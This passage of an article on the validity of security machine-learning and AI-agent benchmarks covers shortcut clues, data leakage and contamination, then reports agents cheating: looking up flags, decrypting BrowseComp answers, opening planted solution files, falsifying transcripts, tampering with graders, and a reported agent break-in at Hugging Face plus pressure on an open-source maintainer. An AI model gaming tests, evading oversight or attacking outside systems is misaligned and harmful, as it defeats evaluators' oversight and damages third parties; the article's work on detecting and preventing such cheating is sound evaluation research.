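Errors in the labels can complicate a retest too. CADE is designed to detect kinds of attack missing from its training data. On CIC-IDS2018, it had access to timestamps, a strong clue because the attacks took place in short periods. When Flood and colleagues removed them, CADE's F1 score for infiltration attacks fell from 0.9999 to 0.0537. But on a version of the dataset with corrected labels and features, the score without timestamps was 0.9964. For password guessing over SSH, a remote login service, it fell from 0.4968 to 0 on the corrected version.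 Testing only one version, or only one kind of attack, would have been misleading about how much CADE needed the timestamps.

The result also depends on whether researchers retrain the model. Arp and colleagues tested two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code on entries to a programming contest. Many contestants pasted the same personal template into every entry, including parts they never used. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both programs. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The programs had relied heavily on the unused code but could learn to perform nearly as well without it.

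### Code samples that do not contain the answer

A high score is suspicious when the input doesn't contain enough information to solve the task. VulDeePecker is a neural network that labels short pieces of source code as vulnerable or safe. Arp and colleagues examined its dataset of 39,757 samples, which concerned buffers (fixed-size blocks of memory). A buffer of 32 bytes appeared 116 times, 115 of them in safe code. A buffer of 1,024 bytes appeared 100 times, 96 of them in safe code.

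These sizes gave away the label, but they can't explain VulDeePecker's score by themselves. They occurred only 216 times, and the data preparation replaced each number with a generic name such as INT1, which hid buffer sizes from the network. Without a buffer's size, however, it is often impossible to determine whether data will overflow it. The preparation also cut each sample to 50 tokens (words and symbols), which could remove other necessary information.

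Arp and colleagues then tried a much simpler classifier that used only sequences of three tokens and could not follow how data moved through a program. At the same false alarm rate of 2.9%, it caught 96.3% of the vulnerable samples, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker, and its model was about 18 times smaller. They concluded that VulDeePecker was probably combining telltale tokens rather than following the movement of data.

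*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) found the same difficulty across much of the field. It reviewed 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning. In 88% of them, a model had to judge whether a single function (a self-contained block of code) was vulnerable without being given the rest of the software. One function in a popular dataset divides by a number called num_splits, so it crashes if that number is zero. Whether the number can be zero depends on the code that calls the function, which the model isn't given.

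Two of the researchers examined 300 functions labelled as vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets. Only 151 were vulnerable, and confirming each one required information from outside the function. Yet a classifier given only how many times each word appeared in a function scored about as well as the leading methods.

Word counts may still carry some relevant information. A function that copies memory is probably riskier than one that formats a date, and a program that ranks code by risk could help a reviewer decide where to start. But that is a much weaker claim than saying the program can find vulnerabilities. Risse and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence these methods could find them from a single function.

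### Clues in agent tasks

Security agents usually face a benchmark without training on its tasks, so they have less opportunity to learn quirks such as a particular time-to-live value. (If they have seen the tasks, they may simply remember the answers, which is a separate problem.) But language models know a great deal about how security puzzles work, and small details can tell them where to look:

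| Clue | How it narrows the search | Possible change for a retest |
|---|---|---|
| A title or category that hints at the flaw | Suggests which technique to try | Use a neutral title |
| A short list of files, or a revealing file name | Suggests where the flaw is | Provide the whole project and rename the file |
| A known flag format | Tells the agent what to search for | Require an answer with no recognisable pattern |
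| One outdated component on a new system | Marks the deliberate weak point | Add other outdated components without usable flaws |

In Cybench's MOTP task, one of the few files in the prompt is called google2fa.php. Someone familiar with these puzzles would probably open it early. In a real audit, the same file might be one of thousands.

Whether a clue is irrelevant depends on what the score is supposed to measure. CyberGym's main task gives the agent a description of the flaw. This is reasonable for testing whether an agent can reproduce a reported flaw, since developers often receive such reports. The description would be a shortcut if someone used the same score as evidence that the agent can discover flaws by itself.

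### Planting false clues

Adding misleading clues is another way to learn what an agent relies on. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) built 11 web challenges to test this and did not publish them before the tests, so no model could have memorised their solutions. Six models attempted each challenge five times without false clues and captured 136 flags in 330 attempts (41%). GPT-5 captured the most, with 32 in 55 attempts, and Mistral Small 4 captured the fewest, with 14.

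The researchers then added 14 false clues to the websites, one at a time, leaving the real flaw, its solution and the flag unchanged. One clue directed visitors to a fake administration page, another mentioned a decoy backup file, and another showed a false flag format. The researchers tested three models on all 14 clues, and GPT-5 on only the five clues that had most harmed the other models' performance. The reported results cover the five challenges that the models had solved most often.

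GPT-OSS 120B was the most easily misled. With false clues meant to redirect it or get it to explore, it typically lost about half to two-thirds of the flags it would normally capture. Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. When the models still captured the flag, they typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. On one challenge that Gemma usually solved in about ten turns, a false error page added 39 turns, although Gemma still solved it every time.

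Following a false clue did not always lead to failure. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited a decoy in 57% of runs, but solved 87% of those, compared with 85% of the rest. GPT-OSS solved 28% of the runs in which it visited a decoy, compared with 65% of the rest, and it spent much longer on the decoys. The decoys may not have caused all of this difference, because an agent that is already struggling may be more likely to explore them.

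The evidence on individual clues is weak. With the false flag format, DeepSeek's successes on one challenge fell from 4 of 5 runs to 2 of 5. If the clue had no effect, a drop at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time, and the researchers made dozens of such comparisons. They also chose the five challenges partly because the models had done well on them in the clean runs. Some of those good results were probably luck, so the scores might have fallen slightly in a second round even without false clues. Repeating the clean runs would show by how much.

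Golinelli and colleagues note that they didn't test the effect of adding harmless text of similar length, and that agents might have done better if told to expect deception. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, is well behind current ones. *AgentLSD* shows that some agents act on hints without checking them properly, but not how much helpful hints raise scores on existing benchmarks. Evaluators would have to remove those hints to measure that.

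### A procedure for agent benchmarks

Evaluators can adapt the approach that worked on the old datasets by first testing a crude baseline that lacks the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. For a web challenge, this could be a script that downloads every page it can reach and searches for text in the flag format. For a code task, evaluators could show a model only the title and file names and ask it to guess which file contains the flaw. If it picks the right file out of ten 60% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, the title and file names give strong clues to the answer.

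Evaluators should look for clues on a separate set of tasks, as Mahoney and Chan did with week 2, because someone who tries a hundred clues on the final test will probably find one that appears to work by chance. Evaluators should also decide in advance which clues would be available in practice, so that the results don't influence their judgment.

Evaluators next remove one suspected clue and keep everything else the same. If they rename a file, they must update every reference to it and run the known solution again, because a broken program would also lower the score. A harmless change of the same kind, such as renaming a file unrelated to the flaw, is a useful control. The evaluators then run the agent on both versions with the same model, scaffold and budget.

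If removing a clue barely changes the score, evaluators should inspect some successful runs for other clues and try removing several together. Removing three bytes from the VPN classifier's input did not change its score, even though the classifier depended on shortcuts throughout the first part of that input. New tasks that require the same skill but differ in surface details can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought to remove.

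Comparing results task by task makes a real difference easier to detect. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks in their original form and 55 after the evaluators remove a clue. It fails 20 tasks it had solved and solves 5 it had failed. If the clue made no difference, those 25 changed results should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen only about 0.4% of the time. The clue probably helped, and the agent's score without it is closer to 55% than 70%.

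## Finding out whether the system had access to the answers

A system can also score well because it has already seen the answers. Arp and colleagues call the general problem data snooping, where a program learns from data it would not have in practice. It takes three forms. In test snooping, researchers use the test set during development, for example to decide which features to keep. In temporal snooping, they ignore time order, so the program learns from examples newer than the ones it has to judge. In selective snooping, they clean the data using information nobody would have had at the time, for example by removing outliers based on statistics for the whole dataset.

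Researchers often give a system access to the answers by accident. A common mistake is to calculate how rare each word is across the entire dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The program never sees a test label, but the test set still influences what it learns. Popular public datasets also leak information gradually, because researchers design new methods around their quirks as these become well known, even if nobody trains on the test records. Arp and colleagues recommend also testing on more recent data.

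Many researchers who used the KDD data made a cruder mistake. Tavallaee and colleagues found that they often drew both their training and test records from the contest's training set, where very simple methods reached about 98% accuracy. This left out the new attack types in the real test set and put copies of the same record in both the training and test data. A record that occurs 300 times has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random 1% sample, so a program could label many test records by matching them to copies in its training data.

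### Malware detectors that trained on the future

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much chronological order matters for malware detection. It tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Researchers usually test such detectors with ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the apps at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set.

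Malware comes in families of closely related variants. After a random split, the training data probably contains relatives of most of the malware in the test, whereas in practice a detector also meets families that did not exist when it was trained. The table shows the F1 scores:

| Choice of training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
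| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row is realistic. In the third row, a detector can do well partly by telling old apps from new ones, since newer apps use Android functions that older ones could not. This is the same problem as with app stores, except that the detector picks up on an app's date instead of its store.

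Snooping explains only part of the drop from the first row to the last. Malware also changes over two years, and a company that retrained its detector every month would probably do better than 0.58. However, the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

An unrealistic mix of apps can hide the effect entirely. When nine in ten apps were malicious in both training and testing, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even with the apps in the correct time order. But a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on that test.

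Even the realistic figures may be slightly too high, because they leave out apps that a detector in use would have to classify. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the source collection, because their labels were doubtful. Arp and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later warned against removing uncertain cases from test data.

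### Why language models are harder to check

Pendlebury and colleagues knew exactly which apps their detectors had trained on, but outsiders rarely know what a language model was trained on. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-4's training data only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". When they reviewed other researchers' work, they could often say only that leakage was "likely present", because a test had been online before the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

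The answers to security tasks are especially likely to be public. After a capture-the-flag competition, players and organisers publish write-ups that explain the solution step by step and sometimes include the flag. When developers fix a vulnerability in open-source software, the fix and a description of it usually become public too. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) reports that the developers of CHECKMATE, a penetration-testing agent, avoided HackTheBox, one of Cybench's sources, because it has so many public write-ups.

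Some developers train on this material deliberately. He et al. list a model called Cipher that learned from 300 HackTheBox write-ups. CTF-Dojo packaged 658 challenges and trained agents on 486 successful runs. This is a reasonable way to teach security, and people learn it the same way, but it makes a high score on other challenges from the same source less impressive.

Memorisation is sometimes obvious. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes a behaviour called soliloquising, in which a model writes out an entire session in one response, including the commands and their supposed output. The model can end with a flag it memorised during training, without ever interacting with the environment.

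Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of a leak by adding some of the test data to the data for fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular task. Leaking 20% of the test data raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the size of the leak.

Simple memorisation would produce a gain of about this size. If a model gets half the answers right and then memorises a fifth of the test, its accuracy rises by 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, though the gain in F1 can't be calculated this simply. The result doesn't show how much a real model gains from its original training, where a benchmark's answers may appear once among trillions of words or hundreds of times in different write-ups. But leading models' CyberGym scores are so close that even a much smaller leak could change their ranking.

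### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

One way to look for contamination without seeing the training data is to compare a model's results on older and newer tasks. Wang and colleagues did this for CyberGym, using the date on which each vulnerability became public:

| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
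| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer tasks. Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect.

That is evidence against a large effect, but the test could easily miss a moderate one because GPT-4.1 solved only eight of the newer tasks. A 95% interval for the gap between its two success rates runs from about 0 to 8 points, so prior exposure could explain anywhere from none to most of its 9.7% success rate. The comparison also assumes that old and new tasks are equally hard. If the newer vulnerabilities were easier, that could hide the effect of contamination.

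Wang and colleagues also argued that the low scores made memorisation unlikely. That argument no longer holds, because leading models now score above 80%. The comparison is also impossible for models with a training cutoff after 21 April 2025, when CyberGym's newest vulnerability became public, because the benchmark has no tasks newer than their cutoff.

### Testing agents in live competitions

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) avoided public solutions by entering agents in competitions that were still under way. Entering each agent as a separate team would have distorted the rankings, but if the agents had shared an account, each could have seen which challenges the others had solved. The researchers therefore put a relay program between the agents and the competition. The agents appeared as one team, each saw only its own progress, and only the first correct flag for each challenge reached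 the scoreboard.

Three models, each with two scaffolds, solved an average of 6.3% of the challenges in five competitions held in 2025. On 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which come from competitions between 2017 and 2023, they solved 14.4%. The models ranked in the same order on both, but their 2025 scores of 7.1%, 6.3% and 5.1% were so close that the matching order could be luck.

Contamination is a plausible reason for the gap, but the live challenges may have been harder. A public rating of the competitions suggested they were broadly comparable in difficulty, though it covers whole events rather than individual challenges. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

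Lee and colleagues also told the agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". With that instruction, two models solved 35 of 360 attempted tasks instead of 49. They took this as a sign of contamination, but it is weak evidence. A model may not be able to ignore what it has memorized, and the instruction could also discourage it from using ordinary security knowledge. A difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the two sets of results were independent.

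### Looking up the answer during a run

An agent with web access can find a task's solution online even if its training data contained nothing about the task. CAISI calls this solution contamination. Using tasks newer than the model does not prevent it.

Lee and colleagues tested this by adding web search to D-CIPHER, one of their two scaffolds. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 lookups. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other eight. In one case it installed the benchmark's Python package, which gives access to every flag, and printed the one it needed.

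Across 180 tasks and three models, the higher rate amounts to 62 extra solutions, so the lookups could account for the entire gain. But some of the searching was legitimate. On another task, the agent read general tutorials about exploiting programs and then worked out the attack itself, as a human player might.

Successful lookups seem to be much rarer when evaluators don't prompt agents to search. CAISI reviewed its old Cybench logs and found only four, three by GPT-5 and one by the earlier model o3. Its instructions hadn't forbidden looking up flags, so it is debatable whether the models broke a rule. Attempts are more common. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model in its analysis tried to cheat in some cyber evaluations, often by searching the internet for solutions.

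In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of 1,056 flags that six models recovered in 1,435 attempts at challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. The logs showed an actual attack for 72.9% of the flags, and human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Of these, 151 were exposed in the environment and only 17 came from memory or an outside source.

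In one Cybench run, the website Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to attack was offline. The model found the competition organisers' public write-up and took the flag from there instead. A grader that checked only the flag would have recorded a success.

The small number of memorised flags is encouraging, but reading the logs can reveal only the crudest kind of memorisation. If a model carries out an attack using a method memorised from a write-up, the log looks the same as if it had discovered the method itself. This may not matter to someone testing whether the agent can exploit a known flaw, but it makes the score misleading as a measure of whether the agent can find new ones.

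### An agent that identified its own test

The most elaborate lookup so far took place on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online and is not a security benchmark. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) reports that after processing about 30 million tokens, agents began to recognise that they were being tested and searched for the benchmark's specification. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness.

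Anthropic's post *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes one such run. The model went through the benchmarks it knew until it identified BrowseComp, then found the benchmark's source code on GitHub. The answers were encrypted, but the code showed how to decrypt them. The model couldn't open the first copy of the answer file, so it found another on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers, as The Decoder reported.

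Anthropic found three more improper solutions by a single agent and marked them wrong, which lowered the agent's score only from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a test with several agents working together, Anthropic found 11 improper solutions, blocked the leaked sources and reran those problems. The agents still solved eight. An agent that looks up an answer may therefore be able to find it properly, so rerunning the problem is more informative than automatically marking it wrong.

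### What the remedies cost

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) sorts the types of contamination by the remedy that each one defeats. This is a useful approach, because a remedy for memorised answers may do nothing about lookups, and the reverse:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Memorisation and lookup | The tasks leak through repeated use | Outsiders can't check the tasks or the grader |
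| Tasks newer than the training cutoff | Memorisation | The agent looks up a recent solution | Few tasks, which soon become too old |
| Live competitions | Memorisation and lookup | The challenges differ in difficulty from earlier ones | Nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions |
| Restricted web access | Lookup | The agent remembers the answer | The agent loses legitimate tools |
| Marker strings | Accidental training on the benchmark's files | Other people's write-ups don't contain the string | Model developers have to cooperate |

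Keeping a benchmark private makes other errors harder to find. Engelen and colleagues could correct CICIDS2017 because its raw traffic was public, whereas users of a private benchmark have to trust its operator. A compromise is to publish a sample of the tasks and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest. For public benchmarks, CAISI suggests the smaller step of sharing the solutions only on request.

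Restricting web access changes what the score measures. A real attacker can use the internet, so AISI has deliberately left access on in some tests. CAISI found that agents mostly used the web to install software, but also to read documentation and, in cryptography tasks, to look up factored numbers in a database. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and allows package installation and selected websites in cyber tests.

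Even then, an agent may be able to get the answer by installing a package. The agent in Lee and colleagues' test got its flag this way, and CAISI saw o3 install a newer version of a program to read the fix it was supposed to write. Evaluators can prevent this by providing a fixed set of packages from before the fix. They could also run the same tasks with and without the wider internet to see how much the score depends on access, but they would still need to inspect the logs to distinguish looking up answers from legitimate research.

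A marker string, or canary, is unique text that benchmark developers put in their files. Model developers can search their training data for it and remove any page that contains it. Evaluators can also check whether a model can reproduce the string, which would be strong evidence that it trained on those files. Failure to reproduce it proves little, since the model may have learned the answers from a write-up without the string. BrowseComp used its marker string as the key to its encrypted answers, so the model that found the string could also decrypt them.

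Rewording tasks is easy but offers little protection. GPT-4.1 wrote CyberGym's descriptions by rephrasing the developers' notes, so a model is less likely to recognise the text, but the code and the flaw are unchanged. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to replace tasks regularly, either with recently disclosed vulnerabilities or with new ones that AI agents generate. They warn that generated tasks could favour models with the same blind spots as the generator. They also suggest keeping some tasks unchanged, because if every task changes, nobody can tell whether a higher score means a better agent or an easier test.

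## Protecting the evaluation from the agent being tested

A detector in the 1999 evaluation could benefit from a flaw in the test only if the flaw was in the traffic it received. It could not look for the answers or alter the scoring program. The closest risk came from the contestants, who, as McHugh had pointed out, could tune their systems to the few machines that attackers targeted. A security agent runs commands on a computer that is part of the test, and its job is to find weaknesses in computers, so it might find the answers or alter the scoring program.

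Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) points out that this doesn't require evaluation awareness. An agent can come across a weakness in the grading while exploring its surroundings during normal work on the task.

### When breaking the test shows ability

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that in security testing, cheating and competence come from the same capability. An agent that is good at breaking into software should also be good at breaking into the software that runs the test. They illustrate this with BrokenBench, a hypothetical benchmark that asks agents to find flaws in C programs. In their example, an agent escapes from its container, reads the answers on the host computer and submits them all without studying the programs.

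They conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-checked cryptographic library and the benchmark runs on an ordinary Linux system, the system may be easier to break than the library.

An agent's skill limits what it can break, but doesn't determine how often it will try. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat in cyber tests. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder. AISI suspects that training has a large influence on how often models try to cheat.

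Agents also seem to cheat more on harder tasks. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, found that agents opened forbidden answer files more often on tasks that took longer to solve. A benchmark is therefore most vulnerable to cheating on its hardest tasks, where success would otherwise be most impressive.

Breaking the test can be evidence of ability. An agent that escapes a well-built sandbox through a previously unknown flaw has probably done something harder than many benchmark tasks, and anyone assessing how dangerous the agent is should record the escape. But an agent can earn the same passing grade by opening a folder of reference solutions, which takes almost no skill.

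If an agent breaks into the evaluation system, its score no longer measures how well it does the tasks, even if the break-in took skill. Suppose one agent can solve 40% of the tasks as intended and another can solve 5%. If both find a weakness that works on every task, both score 100%. Those scores depend on the test's defences, and fixing one setting could return them to 40% and 5%. The evaluator should report the break-in separately, repair the weakness and run the tasks again.

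An impossible task also can't meet Abdelnabi and colleagues' condition, because no environment is harder to break than a target with no way in. Checking that every task has a solution therefore helps protect the environment as well as the grading.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily agents can cheat on ten popular benchmarks. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark grades its tasks, look for weaknesses, and build a program that scores as high as possible without solving any of the tasks. The program may use only information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack's programs achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks and scored below 90% on the other, AgentBench.

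The audit found 219 flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes. The table shows which classes directly enabled the cheating. Four benchmarks appear twice because each had two major flaws.

| Defect | Benchmarks affected | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader share the same space | 4 | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Grader trusts results that the agent can alter | 4 | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
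| Answers are within the agent's reach | 2 | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Grader executes material that the agent supplies | 2 | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Grader matches text too loosely | 1 | WebArena |
| Scoring rules have gaps | 1 | MLE-Bench |
| Agent can manipulate a model judge | 0 | |
| Agent has excessive permissions | 0 | |

Most of the ten audited benchmarks test software engineering or the use of computers and websites, and NetArena concerns computer networks. None is a security benchmark, so the audit doesn't show how common these defects are in security benchmarks, but some clearly have them. CVE-Bench originally put the agent on the same network as a server that its grader relied on, and some of the flags that Milner and colleagues traced had been exposed in the environment. Cybench does better because it keeps the real flag on a separate server.

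The audit also shows only that cheating was possible, not that it had inflated published scores. Wang, Li and colleagues do cite one model whose score was inflated this way. IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

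Some defects were much easier to repair than others. A coding agent patched the benchmarks, and BenchJack then attacked them again. Over three rounds, the share of tasks open to cheating fell below 10% on four benchmarks, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, although a stronger attacker might still find a way to cheat on those two. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a patch stopped the original method but BenchJack found new ones. When the agent and grader run in the same environment, the designers usually have to rebuild the benchmark to separate them.

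### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents turn known flaws into working attacks. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

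OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with its filters against dangerous security work turned off to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. Some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the repository to ask for help, and others replied. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

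Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had also read the benchmark's paper, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which sets two conditions for success. The agent must submit the correct flag, and a second agent, acting as a judge, must read the record of the run and confirm that the first one used the intended flaw.

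The agents expected the judge to reject their flags. They spent the next few days trying to make false successes look genuine by replacing targets with easier versions, interfering with the grader and falsifying records.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. An agent found exposed login credentials on 10 July, and agents broke into the company's systems the next day. About 700 agents joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that their main motive was to learn how the grader worked by finding records of other ExploitGym runs.

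OpenAI's own technical report differs in emphasis, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better, because the agents could already produce the flags. However, METR's investigation was limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, studied only events up to 13 July and could not run the main model. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

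### What the incident means for the scores

OpenAI did not include the judge in its version of ExploitGym. METR concluded that an agent could have passed just by submitting a flag it had worked out from the way the benchmark generated flags. A score from this version therefore measures how many flags the agents submitted, and is poor evidence of how many attacks they carried out. METR did not establish how many agents submitted such flags, so the size of the error is unknown.

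The choice of checks could also affect comparisons between published scores. In the original paper, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks, or 13.4%, with a two-hour limit and both conditions in force. A score published in June for the same model was 25.95%. More time might explain the difference, but readers would need to know whether the second test used a judge.

Cheating can also lower a score. Some agents neglected their own tasks, and some deliberately disabled their targets to learn how the system would respond. Agents with the same task also shared their work, so their attempts were not independent and the usual margin of error would be too narrow.

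ExploitGym's impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, were ones no model had ever solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents using more reasoning effort were also more likely to join the board.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If the same share of tasks is affected, even the lower figure means that about 269 tasks cannot be solved as intended, roughly 70 more than the number no model has solved. The estimate may be too high, or agents may have obtained some flags by another route. Reviewing the successful runs on those tasks would help settle the question.

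### Separating the agent from the grader

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, which rely on the agent's restraint, from outer protections, which physically or technically limit what it can do. They argue that security benchmarks depend too heavily on inner protections. A better design runs the grader on a machine the agent can't reach, keeps the answers there, and tests the agent's work in a fresh environment. The grader should never accept the agent's report that it succeeded.

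ExploitGym kept each flag outside the area where the agent had permission to work, but this didn't help once agents could predict the flags. The shared repository also gave them a way around OpenAI's network restrictions. Evaluators therefore need to treat package servers, caches and logging systems as part of the test. They should also generate flags from a secret that changes between runs.

OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to work inside virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls. This should limit the harm from a single mistake, but virtual machines can have flaws too. Agents in the July evaluation had already gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

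Isolation also makes some tests less realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate evaluation in July 2026 in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

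AISI had given these agents the access they used, so they did not have to escape from a sandbox. Some task instructions also wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding checks that agents can solve the tasks by the intended route.

### Planting marker values

Evaluators can also hide random marker values in places an honest agent has no reason to look. If one of these values appears in the agent's output, the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have. Unlike the marker strings used to detect contamination, these markers detect cheating during the test.

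Roth and colleagues similarly planted files with each task's reference solution and tests in 89 Terminal-Bench environments, putting them in an extra folder and recording whether the agent accessed them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs with no warning, in 15.9% with a general warning not to exploit weaknesses, and in none when told specifically to avoid files containing solutions or tests.

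The general warning is the most realistic of these conditions, because evaluators can't warn against a specific weakness they don't know about. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs without a warning and 59.8% with the general warning, but with fewer than 90 tasks in each condition, the increase could be due to chance. Naming the weakness may not be enough either, because the model still opened the files in 16.3% of runs when the instructions told it not to read the folder containing them.

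An alarm does not always mean that the agent tried to deceive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The score would still not be a valid measure of whether it could solve the task unaided.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because planted files detect only the kinds of cheating their designers anticipated. Even zero alarms in 89 independent runs would be consistent with agents opening the files in about 3% of runs. Rankings also vary by test. Among four models, GLM-5.2 opened Roth and colleagues' planted files most often but cheated least often on ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by violating the task's specification.

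### Reviewing what the agent did

Transcripts can reveal cheating that planted markers miss. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not affected those results. It also uses a model to look for cheating, but treats the model's count as a lower bound.

Evaluators can't rely on asking the agent whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

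The transcript may also be false. METR found altered command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident. The changes it found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible if those logs accurately recorded false outputs, but such outputs could still mislead a reviewer.

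Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend recording file access, network activity and commands from outside the agent's environment. A reviewer can then compare the transcript with a record that the agent shouldn't be able to change. This protection fails if the agent takes control of the recording system, which therefore needs its own isolation.

Reviewing many long transcripts is expensive. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits and had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. Using a different model and having people check a sample would reduce that risk.

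Someone also has to act on what the monitoring finds. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### Paying for an attack before release

Benchmark developers can look for weaknesses before release by paying to run an agent that tries to cheat. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest setting a budget, such as $10,000, and treating the environment as effectively secure if the agent can't break it for that amount. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee security. It provides some assurance if honest solutions cost less than the budget, because cheating would then probably cost more than solving the task honestly.

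Whether $10,000 is enough depends on how much the tested agents can spend. In the ExploitGym paper, GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per task, so a $10,000 attack would have nearly 300 times the budget of one isolated agent. But running all 898 tasks cost about $31,000, so agents able to share discoveries would have a larger combined budget than the attacker.

The attacking agent should be at least as capable as the agents that will take the test, with the same tools and network access. Developers should repeat the attack when a stronger model becomes available and after every repair, since BenchJack often found another way in after a repair. They should also attack the whole system that will run the benchmark. An audit of ExploitGym's code alone would not have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's shared repository.

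## Choosing baselines and measures of success

Even when nobody cheats and the grader works, evaluators have to decide what to count and what to compare the result with. McHugh thought Lincoln Laboratory made both decisions badly, and people who report agent scores face similar ones.

### What counts as one decision

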